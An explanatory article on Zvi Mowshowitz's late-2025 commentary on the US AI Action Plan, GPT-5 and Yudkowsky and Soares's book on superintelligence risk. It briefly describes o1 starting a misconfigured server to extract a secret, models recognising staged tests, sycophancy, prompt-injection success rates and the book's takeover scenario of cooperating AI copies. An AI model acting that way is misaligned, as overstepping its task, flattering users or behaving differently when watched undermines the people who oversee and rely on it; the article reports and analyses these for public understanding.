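# Zvi Mowshowitz's posts of late 2025: the AI Action Plan, GPT-5 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

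## Who is Zvi Mowshowitz, and how does he write about AI?

Zvi Mowshowitz is a writer in New York whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is mainly about artificial intelligence. Between July and December 2025 he published long commentaries on the main AI events of those months: a White House policy plan, the launches of four new models, an interview with the researcher Andrej Karpathy, and a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He went through most of this material nearly line by line.

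Mowshowitz told Patrick McKenzie, in the podcast episode *Bet on it*, that he spent about ten years playing the collectible card game *Magic: The Gathering* professionally and writing about it. After that he bet on sports, founded a personalised-medicine company called MetaMed that never found enough customers, traded at Jane Street Capital, and traded cryptocurrency for a year or so. He dates his first public post on Covid to 2 March 2020 and his first weekly one to 17 April in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*. As the pandemic wound down, he joked that weekly AI posts should replace the Covid ones, and his readers insisted that he follow through.

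His betting helps explain how he reads. He told McKenzie that a sports bettor can look at a hundred markets in a day, leave nearly all of them alone and bet where the bookmaker has made one big mistake. In his list of his best older posts, he writes more generally that finding a bias in a complex model is easier, and often more profitable, than building a more accurate one. He takes the same approach in most of his AI commentary, starting from someone else's document and looking for its mistakes.

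Mowshowitz says he publishes about five newsletter posts a week, including one long AI roundup, and puts nothing behind a paywall. The primary version is on Substack, and he posts full copies to LessWrong, as he told that site's readers in the 2023 edition of *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better by weighing evidence explicitly. Mowshowitz counts himself a member, but not an effective altruist (a follower of the movement to do the most good per dollar or per career). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the rationalists' best-known essays, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Mowshowitz reviewed in September 2025. Mowshowitz already knew Yudkowsky's work and has called the essays "pretty great".

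### The vocabulary

Each weekly roundup opens with what he calls mundane utility, the everyday practical value people get from AI. He distinguishes this from underlying capability, meaning how hard a problem a model can solve. For example, a chatbot that stops inventing references becomes far more useful to a law student, even if it can't solve harder problems than it could last year.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. For example, a single system might be able to do the work of both a tax accountant and a software engineer. People define AGI differently, and some disputes about when it will arrive are really about the definition. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy defines it as AI that does any economically valuable task at human level or better.

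Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, but only at chess; a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, business, persuasion and almost everything else. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use the word in this sense, and so does Mowshowitz, who objects to Meta using it to sell smart glasses. Timelines are estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Someone who used to expect AGI in 2030 and now expects it in 2035 has lengthened their timelines.

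METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent finishes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, published with the model. (Google says "model card", and Mowshowitz uses both terms.) Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, covers coding and computer use, honesty, resistance to misuse, the model's capacity for sabotage and its possible welfare. It also covers evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers might build a fake company inbox to see whether a model will leak a secret. If the model remarks in its reasoning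 that the inbox looks staged, and then behaves well, the testers have learned little about what it would do with a real one.

The terms "sycophancy" and "preemption" also come up often. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes had a supposed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, from an earlier conversation with GPT-4o. GPT-5's reply identified serious errors in the proof and attributed them to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Preemption is federal action that overrides or discourages state laws, as when Congress bars the states from enforcing their own rules on AI.

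### What he believed by mid-2025

Mowshowitz told McKenzie that he had worried about extinction from AI since about 2007. In 2023 he wrote that everyone will die unless people solve a set of "impossibly hard problems" on the first try. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, interviewed him before the summer of 2025 in *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode whose title also mentions Mowshowitz's rising "p(doom)". The term is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. When they spoke again that autumn, in *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, Labenz found that his p(doom) was slightly higher and his timelines were modestly longer.

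That fear concerns superintelligence. Mowshowitz wrote in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people "can probably muddle through" with less capable AI. He uses the current models all day, recommends them to readers and opposes those who want to shut them down. He also advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund on grants to AI safety groups, so he has a stake in the field.

### The posts

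Mowshowitz timed his posts to the news. The Trump administration revealed its AI Action Plan in the week of a Washington summit on 23 July (Brookings, *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, 2025), and he responded with *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and the programmer Simon Willison published notes from two weeks of early access the same day in *GPT-5* (2025). Mowshowitz spread his coverage over several posts, from *GPT-5s Are Alive: Basic Facts, Benchmarks and the Model Card* to *GPT-5s Are Alive: Synthesis*.

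*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) came out on 16 September. Mowshowitz had already accidentally emailed his review to subscribers. He rescheduled it for 19 September and in the meantime published a collection of other people's reactions, *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*.

Mowshowitz also gave each of the autumn's models more than one post. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and Willison (2025) tried it the same day. In *Monthly Roundup #36* (2025) Mowshowitz promised to begin on Gemini that Friday. He gave one post to its model card and another, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, to its abilities. In *AI #144* he admitted that his judgement of Gemini as the best model available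 had lasted about five hours before Opus 4.5 displaced it. In the same roundup he announced a post on Opus's safety for that Friday and one on its capabilities for the Monday; *AI #145* lists both.

The first column below lists the dates of the events. The second lists the days Mowshowitz announced, except for 24 November, which follows from his remark about the five hours.

| Occasion | Posts | Verdict in brief |
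|---|---|---|
| America's AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* | Good on substance, whatever the rhetoric |
| GPT-5, 7 August | *Basic Facts, Benchmarks and the Model Card*, then others ending with *Synthesis* | Good but not great; oversold |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 16 September | *No, Seriously* (launch week); *Book Review* (19 September) | Recommended, with "probably" added to the title |
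| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September | More than one post | Superhuman in many domains, like GPT-5 (a remark in the Karpathy post) |
| Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Karpathy, autumn | *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* | Fun and frustrating; a decade is too long a wait for working agents |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | Model card post (from 21 November); *Vast Intelligence* (24 November) | Brilliant, but apt to bend its answers |
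| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | *Model Card, Alignment and Safety* (28 November); *Claude Opus 4.5 Is The Best Model Available* (1 December) | Probably the best model |

### How he works through a document

The Action Plan post shows Mowshowitz's method most clearly. He kept the plan's headings in order, listed the proposals under each as short items, mostly in his own words, and then commented on them. He warned readers at the start that he was condensing. The part on open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, had five proposals. He called three of them purely good and was indifferent to a fourth, a promise to publish another plan. The remaining proposal, about small businesses, gave him pause because he could read it in two ways. If officials meant to help small firms adopt AI of any kind, he supported it. If they meant to steer firms towards open models, he thought it a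 mistake, because he considered closed models better and thought a firm that gave up OpenAI or Google for an open model might later switch to a Chinese one.

This is a good way to find out what a policy document would do, and it makes it hard for him to condemn a text for its tone. But readers get dozens of small verdicts, many no longer than "okay, sure", and must largely trust him to combine them into an overall judgment.

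Mowshowitz also checks the arithmetic in system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gave results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent reading it. Attackers succeeded 6 percent of the time with one attempt and 56.8 percent with ten. Mowshowitz pointed out that if the ten attempts were independent, the second figure should be about 46 percent (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Rounding can't explain the gap, since even a 6.5 percent rate would give only 49 percent. He quoted GPT-5's explanation, that the model "learns the attacker's intent", but a simpler one would be that attackers improve their wording after each failure. Under either explanation, his practical conclusion holds that users should expect the model to fail where an attacker can keep trying. He also divided the card's 9,000 hours of outside testing by its 400 testers, got 22.5 hours each,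 and said he would have liked more.

After discussing the document, he turns to the reactions, which are mostly posts on X, with some reviews and essays. He quotes them at length and argues with many of them. In his collection of reactions to the book, he answered three objections from the economist Robin Hanson, granting that one was reasonable and saying that another attacked a claim the book never made. He relies more on reactions when he covers a new model, because a developer's benchmarks are a poor guide to daily use. This is one reason his posts on capabilities tend to follow the ones on safety.

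He bases his overall verdict on all this reading, but usually puts it first, often in the title. The GPT-5 synthesis opens with a list of takeaways, then gives the evidence. He was still using the procedure in 2026. In *Claude Opus 5: The System Card*, he goes through Anthropic's card section by section, skipping the introduction because it had not changed.

Mowshowitz uses a different layout for podcasts. In the Karpathy post, each main bullet reports a speaker's point, and the nested bullets give Mowshowitz's replies. Quotation marks show exact words; everything else is paraphrase. In one main bullet, Karpathy argues that models memorise too much and that researchers should look for a small "cognitive core". Below it, Mowshowitz says that he doesn't get it, predicts that the idea is wrong and adds that he would like to remember more than he does. The layout makes it easy to see who thinks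 what, but it also gives Mowshowitz the last word on every point, and readers see the speaker's views mainly through his summary.

### Where the method is weak

Mowshowitz is open about most of the limits. In the GPT-5 synthesis, he says he had been "too busy to code anything since before Opus 4" and had not tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Yet in the same post he names GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 as plausible choices for coding, and flatly rejects an OpenAI employee's claim that GPT-5 is far better at software engineering. He may well have been right, but he was relying on the experience of whoever had posted about it in the first days after a confused launch. By late November he had some experience of his own. In *AI #144* he reports using Opus 4.5 for coding too, and says he had not tried xAI's Grok 4.1.

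Mowshowitz wrote that, as someone without expertise, he found it hard to know whether the Action Plan's proposals for the Defense Department were the right ones. He also sometimes asks a chatbot for facts. When Karpathy put pure knowledge work at 10 to 20 percent of the economy, Mowshowitz countered with a 2012 McKinsey figure and an estimate of 30 to 35 percent, both of which he got by asking Claude Sonnet.

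Mowshowitz also writes quickly. He says on the newsletter's page that he cannot fully fact-check everything, that he often corrects posts after the emails have gone out, and that he does not know whether he makes too many errors or too few. He trims and reformats quotations, usually without marking the change, though he did flag it when he turned Sam Altman's running commentary on the GPT-5 launch into a reordered list. He tells readers to check the original where it matters.

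## Why did he praise both the US AI Action Plan and a book that calls for a halt?

Mowshowitz judged the two documents by different standards. He thought the plan was about as good as anything this White House would have approved, and that the book's warning was probably true. He recommended the book without adopting its call for a halt.

### The White House plan

President Trump ordered the AI Action Plan in January 2025 and gave his advisers 180 days to write it. The White House released it on 23 July with three executive orders. According to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, the orders covered permits for data centres, "woke AI" in government purchasing, and AI exports.

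In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio described AI development as a race. They wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, and that winning will bring a "new golden age of human flourishing". The plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers cutting regulation, encouraging open models and getting businesses and agencies to use AI. The second, infrastructure, covers data centres, chip factories and the electricity grid. The third, diplomacy and security, covers AI exports to allies, export controls on chips, tests for national-security risks, and biosecurity. Each heading has a list of recommended actions, many of which name a lead agency. The plan is not a law, and agencies still had to carry out nearly all of it.

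### Why he called it "pretty good"

Mowshowitz had expected the AI Action Plan to be much worse. He tried to ignore its insults and slogans, went through the proposals, and concluded that a much better plan could hardly have won approval "given who was doing the approving". His usual complaint was that a clause was too weak to achieve its aim.

He was happiest about safety clauses he had not expected. One proposed a federal programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model in check even if it misbehaves) and robustness against attack. Another directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to work with developers to evaluate the most capable models for national-security risks. Mowshowitz called this excellent, but asked how the government would ensure that it tested models before release,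 and what it would do if it found a problem.

He also liked the proposal to check the physical location of exported chips, which surprised him because the same administration had been willing to sell Nvidia's H20 chips directly to China. He wrote that biosecurity was the biggest practical danger in the near term. The White House proposed to make screening a condition of federal funding for labs, and to help companies that make DNA to order share information about suspicious customers. He thought these steps were nowhere near sufficient but still very helpful.

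Mowshowitz worried about how the plan treated state AI laws. The White House wanted agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit that funding where state rules might make it less effective. It added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but Mowshowitz could not tell how much protection that gave. He would have been pleased if the targets were laws on algorithmic discrimination or obstacles to building data centres. His concern was that they might include New York's RAISE Act, a bill on safety rules for the most advanced models, or that the White House might be trying to revive a moratorium on state AI laws, which had recently failed in Congress. Trump's speech at the launch did not reassure him, because Trump called for a single federal standard and told companies that one state must not hold them up.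 The Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* contains a similar reading of the funding clause, in which agencies could reward or penalise states at their own discretion and universities in disfavoured states might lose research grants.

The other worrying clause would limit federal purchases of language models to developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". Mowshowitz feared that officials would impose their own idea of neutrality, as he thought the Biden administration had done. The accompanying executive order mostly calmed him, because it covers only federal purchasing and a company can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. He predicted that agencies would keep buying the same models. He wrote that he would start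 to worry if officials used the order's demand for truthfulness to settle contested questions about gender.

He then listed what the plan lacked. The White House embraced geothermal, fission and fusion power but left out wind, batteries and especially solar, which he expected the country to depend on for some time. It proposed to train workers for AI infrastructure but ignored the quicker route of admitting skilled immigrants. The plan did not mention AGI, superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI. He also wanted the clause on international governance to do more than "promote innovation". He argued that a country in a race may cut corners at home, but that international standards exist to stop everyone from doing so.

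Mowshowitz overstated one of these complaints. He wrote that the opening acknowledges no downside risks at all, but on its second page the White House promises to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", a single clause that names no particular risk. He was also generous about the plan's silence on AGI. He believed that the people who wrote the plan were preparing for AGI as best they could without saying so, but he offered little evidence beyond the clauses themselves.

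He could praise people who did not share his fears because he thought they should take much the same next steps as people who did. He argued that someone who gives humanity a 90 percent chance of a good outcome should want nearly the same precautions as someone who gives it 10 percent. He also saw little conflict between safety and speed at current levels of effort on safety, since nobody can deploy a system they can't rely on.

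### The dispute on LessWrong

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented on the post there that the plan was close to the worst piece of policy work he had seen. He argued that the race rhetoric was its real content. Because most of the clauses are vague and none is binding, he expected officials to interpret them by the document's tone, drop those that hinder a race and add others that help it. If Habryka is right, the rhetoric Mowshowitz set aside was the most important part of the plan.

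Habryka disliked most of the clauses too. He went through the table of contents marking headings as bad, and considered chip manufacturing the worst. He argued that because so few companies can make advanced chips, they are the obvious place for governments to apply pressure if they ever agree to slow AI down, and new factories would make that pressure less effective. He approved of the research on control and of planning for AI incidents, but considered them minor beside the push for chips and data centres. He compared himself to an analyst working to prevent nuclear war whose colleagues applaud a plan to triple the arsenal because it also provides some iodine against fallout.

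Mowshowitz answered that, given what the administration had already said and done, the plan left the prospects for a treaty no worse than they had been a week earlier. He denied that it came close to the "full economic mobilization" that Habryka saw in it, and repeated that he could hardly imagine a better report from the people in charge. Habryka replied that the same administration had published reports with all sorts of positions, so a plan that left out the race was quite possible. He also objected to the word "good", which he said readers don't normally take to mean "terrible, but less destructive than the alternatives".

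After the two talked, Mowshowitz conceded part of the point. He wrote that he should have stressed more how terrible he found both the rhetoric and the administration's overall path, and that he planned to say so in a weekly roundup. Another commenter urged him not to, arguing that plenty of people already comment on Trump's rhetoric. This commenter thought Mowshowitz could do more good by sticking to policy detail, such as what agencies are supposed to do under the plan and who has a workable scheme for responding to a serious AI accident.

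Mowshowitz conceded part of Habryka's objection, but he never granted the claim that the tone would decide how officials used the clauses. His comparison with realistic alternatives was a stronger argument, but it supports only a verdict like "better than I feared", and many readers would have taken his title to mean more.

### What the book argues

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues roughly as follows.

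1. Machines can become better than people at predicting the world and at steering it towards a chosen outcome. The laws of physics allow it, and companies are trying to build such machines.
2. Developers grow these systems and do not design them piece by piece. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read a system's aims from the numbers.
3. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue success persistently. In one security exercise OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to extract a secret from a server that someone had failed to start. It found a way to start the server so that it handed over the secret directly.
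4. The aims a system ends up with will differ from the ones its trainers had in mind. Evolution selected people for having children, and they came to love ice cream and use birth control.
5. A superintelligence could get its way against human opposition, and keeping people alive would almost never be the most efficient way to fulfil its strange aims. It would not have to hate anyone.
6. People would get only one try. Experiments on weaker systems are a poor guide to the first superintelligence, and if that one has the wrong aims nobody will be left to correct it.

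Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must stop everyone from trying to build superintelligence. They propose a treaty under which the computing power for advanced AI would be kept where inspectors from several countries can monitor it. They suggest a very low limit, with international monitoring for anyone who has more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They would also ban the publication of research into more efficient AI techniques. If a country outside the treaty started a forbidden data centre, the members would ask it to stop and offer it equal terms to join. If that failed, they would destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional air strikes, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares do not want any one country to stop alone.

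### What he endorsed

In his review, Mowshowitz accepted almost all of the argument and encouraged everyone to read the book, which he called the best treatment of the problem for non-experts he had seen. His main correction was to put "probably" before "dies". In *No, Seriously*, his collection of early reactions, he called 98 percent confidence in extinction extreme, but "a lot less absurd than 2%".

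Part of his doubt came from an idea he credits to Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies the behaviour of language models. With enough skill, developers might train a model that tries to do what they should have asked for, and so makes up for small errors in the goals they gave it. Mowshowitz was not optimistic about this, but could imagine worlds in which it works. He gave another reason for hope in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People will have some time, probably years rather than decades, with AIs whose ability lies between a dull person's and Einstein's, and they could use that time well.

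Mowshowitz also picked out the weak points in the book's fictional takeover, which requires that the many copies of one AI cooperate, that this AI get well ahead of its rivals, and that people fail to coordinate a response. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected in his review that a string of unlikely events is very improbable. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story tries many approaches at once and has backups when some fail. This is a good answer about the AI's tactics, but a less convincing one about the cooperation among copies and the lead over rivals. This story needs both, though the book presents it as only one of many ways to lose.

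He was much more cautious about the halt. He agreed that the best outcome would be for everyone to hold off building superintelligence until people understand it far better, and that a pause by one country or company would not help. But he was not convinced that a treaty banning frontier development was the only way to survive. He wanted work to begin at once on the diplomatic and technical groundwork for a treaty, and on enough transparency and government expertise to know whether to use it. He thought the chip limit was low but treated the number as negotiable.

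Mowshowitz thought monitoring was feasible if every government wanted it, but admitted he didn't know what to do in the long run about home computers or scattered groups. He also claimed the regime would restrict practical freedoms less than Britain's Online Safety Act already does. He cited no source for this, and a commenter challenged it.

### Whether the details matter

Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* named Mowshowitz among the bloggers who recommend the book while doubting parts of it. In *More Was Possible*, Collier (2025) also worries about superintelligence, but thinks raising awareness is a poor reason to promote a bad argument. She wrote that different stories about how AI takes over lead to different policies, so a reader can't accept the book's warning and leave the details for later. She thinks the tiny limit on chips makes sense only if the danger comes from a single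 AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that can improve its own code until the amount of hardware hardly matters.

She had a second complaint about the claim that people get one try. If AI improves continuously, even quickly, researchers can study each generation and learn something about the next. She argued that Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore assume a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, and that they barely defend this assumption. She also noted that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AIs by hand, and that he now treats the fact that developers grow them as evidence for it.

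Mowshowitz called Collier's review disappointing. He denied that the book's argument needs a sudden jump or a single AI, and pointed out that the book's own story doesn't rely on a runaway jump. He thought several competing AIs would make things worse because competition leaves less time and money for safety. He also thought progress could be continuous and still too fast to allow a second try, although people would see plenty of warnings first. Collier stood by her claim in the comments.

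Mowshowitz reads the book more accurately than Collier does, since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues about what happens if someone builds superintelligence and leaves open how it arrives. But Collier's point about learning still holds. If the years with middling AIs are a real source of hope, as Mowshowitz says, then how fast AI improves affects both the odds of survival and the case for stopping now. A reader who finishes the book without considering that speed has missed one of his main reasons for hope.

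That doesn't mean Mowshowitz was wrong to recommend the book. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris rejected its thesis and most of its advice, but said he would happily give it to newcomers for its explanation of the basic risk. He suggested that they skip the last part, which contains the policy proposals. Separating the warning from the remedy in this way is sensible, and Mowshowitz could have done it more plainly.

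### Are the two verdicts consistent?

Mowshowitz's praise for the two was mostly consistent because he was answering different questions. In July he asked whether the Action Plan was better than the likely alternatives. When he reviewed the book in September, he asked whether its warning was true and what survival might require. He had already said in July that the plan did not put humanity on a path to survive, so he never offered it as an answer to the problem in the book.

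Mowshowitz came closest to stating a general rule when he answered a critic who had told Yudkowsky and Soares to ask only for politically possible measures. He said this depends on whether small measures help. People who think they do, as he does, should work for them and say that they would also support the larger demand. People who think small measures are nearly useless, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, should say so and ask for what would work. This rule fits his praise for both the plan and the book, but he was inconsistent about the larger demand. Later in the same post he called the halt "an extreme thing that I don't endorse".

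His enthusiasm for chip factories is harder to reconcile with the book. In the Action Plan post he wanted a much bigger push to build them in America, because it could shift the strategic balance. Two months later he wanted governments to lay the groundwork for a treaty that would depend on counting and controlling chips. He could defend both, since inspectors can count chips made in Arizona as easily as chips made in Taiwan. But Habryka had raised this problem in July, and Mowshowitz did not answer it in the thread or in the review. In the review he also remarked that America now looked like the biggest obstacle to a deal with China, which is hard to square with his earlier assurance that a national plan to win the race had made a treaty no less likely.

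### What happened to his worries

He was right to worry about federal action against state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and made states with those laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It singles out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the kind of law Mowshowitz was content to see the government attack, but the task force can challenge others. In July he had written that the danger came mainly from outside the plan, but the December order relies partly on federal money, the same means of pressure he had noticed in the plan.

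He had also asked about testing models before release. Some testing was already happening. Anthropic and OpenAI had given CAISI early access to models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which goes further. Bharath Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national-security agencies must build a secret benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. They must then design a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies and may give the government early access for up to 30 days. The order rules out mandatory licensing. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers that clause the most important in the order. A writer at Just Security argued that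 Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway, because he would have needed a statute to support it.

Within weeks the government was restricting models anyway. In mid-June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as the Brennan Center (2026) reported, and Anthropic withdrew the model until 1 July. The ban came after the model's release and relied on export-control law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the ban to a report from Amazon that someone could bypass the model's safeguards, and criticises officials for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The government then intervened before the general release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer the model only to customers the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

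The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress called it voluntary in name only. The framework was still secret in October, when Adam Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Mowshowitz had complained that the plan's safety clauses lacked enforcement. A year later, the government was willing to hold up a release, but it had not made the rules public.

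These events also partly test Habryka's forecast. The December order fits it well, since officials interpreted a vague clause in favor of the race, but the restrictions of June 2026 do not, because the same White House slowed down two leading American companies. However, the reason for those restrictions was cybersecurity, and a benchmark of hacking skill would not by itself show whether people could keep control of a superintelligence. Losing that control is the danger that Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky and Soares care about most.

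## Did GPT-5 and Andrej Karpathy's forecast persuade him that AI was slowing?

GPT-5 persuaded Mowshowitz a little that AI was slowing, but Karpathy's forecast hardly changed his mind. After GPT-5 launched in August 2025, he thought AGI was less likely to arrive within the next few years, but that people who saw a stall were overreacting. In October he replied to Karpathy that even ten years would be a short time to prepare. By November 2026 he was writing that time was running out.

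### The launch

OpenAI used the name GPT-5 for several models. The basic GPT-5 answered quickly, GPT-5-Thinking reasoned at length before answering, and GPT-5-Pro took longer still and came with the $200-a-month plan. OpenAI also added a router, a program that picks a model for each question, so users would no longer have to choose from a confusing menu.

The router failed for part of GPT-5's first day. The next day, 8 August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the failure and said it had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The router remained unreliable after the repair. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor with early access, found that GPT-5 treated a hard request as easy about two-thirds of the time. Mowshowitz concluded that paying users still had to choose a model before every question, a chore OpenAI had promised to remove. Fortune's *GPT-5's model router ignited a user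 backlash* (2025) covered the complaints within days.

OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o and other older models without warning. Many people missed GPT-4o's warmth, and after heavy protest Altman restored it for subscribers on the $20 plan. Less than two weeks earlier, people in San Francisco had shown a similar attachment by holding a funeral for a retired Claude model, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

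The presentation also had mistakes. A chart about deceptive behaviour showed the wrong number for GPT-5, and a demonstration game let the player jump forever in mid-air. Mowshowitz recalled that the rock band Van Halen's contract banned brown M&M's backstage, because a venue that missed that clause had probably missed the safety clauses too. He thought such carelessness was a bad sign in a company that hopes to manage superintelligence. This is weak evidence, since we can't tell much from a bad slide about how a company tests its models.

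### A better product, but not a much more capable one

Mowshowitz judged the GPT-5 models good but not great. He considered Thinking and Pro substantial upgrades over o3 and o3-Pro, OpenAI's previous reasoning models, but thought the basic GPT-5 was not much better than GPT-4o. He guessed that most of the practical improvement came from fewer hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. He thought GPT-5 added a lot of what he calls "mundane utility" but little underlying capability.

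He blamed much of the disappointment with GPT-5 on its name. GPT-4 had been a huge advance on GPT-3, and people expected GPT-5 to be another. He thought GPT-5 was a big advance on GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released most of the gains in o1 and o3, so users compared it with a model only a few months old.

OpenAI had also held back, so GPT-5 was a poor guide to the best the company could do. Altman said OpenAI could have made another giant model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted it. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed to OpenAI's statements that it had better coding models internally. Hammond added that the methods behind its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad would not reach the public before the end of the year.

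### What he inferred about timelines

Mowshowitz called GPT-5 strong evidence against very rapid scenarios and weak evidence for slower progress in general. He cited what rationalists call conservation of expected evidence. By that rule, if a spectacular GPT-5 would have made someone expect AGI sooner, an ordinary one has to make them expect it later, at least slightly.

An invented example shows why the effect is so uneven. Suppose a forecaster gives a very fast scenario a 10 percent chance. She thinks a spectacular GPT-5 is 60 percent likely in that scenario and 10 percent likely otherwise. When an ordinary GPT-5 appears, her probability for the fast scenario falls by half, to about 5 percent (0.04 ÷ 0.85). Her probability for everything else rises only from 90 to about 95 percent, so if her median was 2035, it will hardly move.

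The best evidence that progress had not stalled came from METR's time horizons. METR times skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the professionals took. For GPT-5, the curve crossed 50 percent at about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50 percent point was not a strict cutoff between success and failure.

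Mowshowitz described this result as right on trend. *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), listed o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 at 1 hour 50. GPT-5's horizon was about half again as long as that of o3, which METR had added less than four months earlier, in April. At that pace, the horizon would double roughly every 200 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and about 135 in 2025. GPT-5 was therefore on the long-run trend and a little behind the recent one, though METR's range is too wide to separate them. Greenblatt drew much the same lesson as Mowshowitz, noting that very fast progress might have meant eight-hour horizons by August and that this had not happened.

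There are two reasons to be cautious about the chart. Mowshowitz suspected that fewer hallucinations could explain all of GPT-5's gain on it, in which case METR had measured better reliability rather than greater intelligence. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's gain at 50 percent reliability was in the harder part of the scale, so this correction does not weaken Mowshowitz's case.

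### The "Reverse DeepSeek Moment"

The week after his launch coverage, Mowshowitz warned that Washington was drawing the wrong conclusion. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the reasoning model r1, and many people panicked that China had caught up. He thought r1 was good but well behind the best American models, and that people had overrated it because of its attractive app, lucky timing and a misleading story about its tiny cost.

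In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* he argued that the same forces were now working against OpenAI. People assumed that GPT-5 had used far more computing power than it had. Many judged it by a broken router or the basic model, and earlier releases made its gains look small. He feared that officials would conclude AGI was no longer a concern, stop preparing for it and loosen controls on chip exports to China. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, reported that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". The Financial Times quoted analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and was focused on the market share of American chips and models.

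Mowshowitz showed that there was talk of an AI slowdown, but not that it changed any decisions. He conceded that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had been arguing for market share for months, and that the administration had made its chip deals before GPT-5 came out. People used the launch as a new argument for a policy they already wanted. Any complacency also didn't last, since the same administration restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI the following June.

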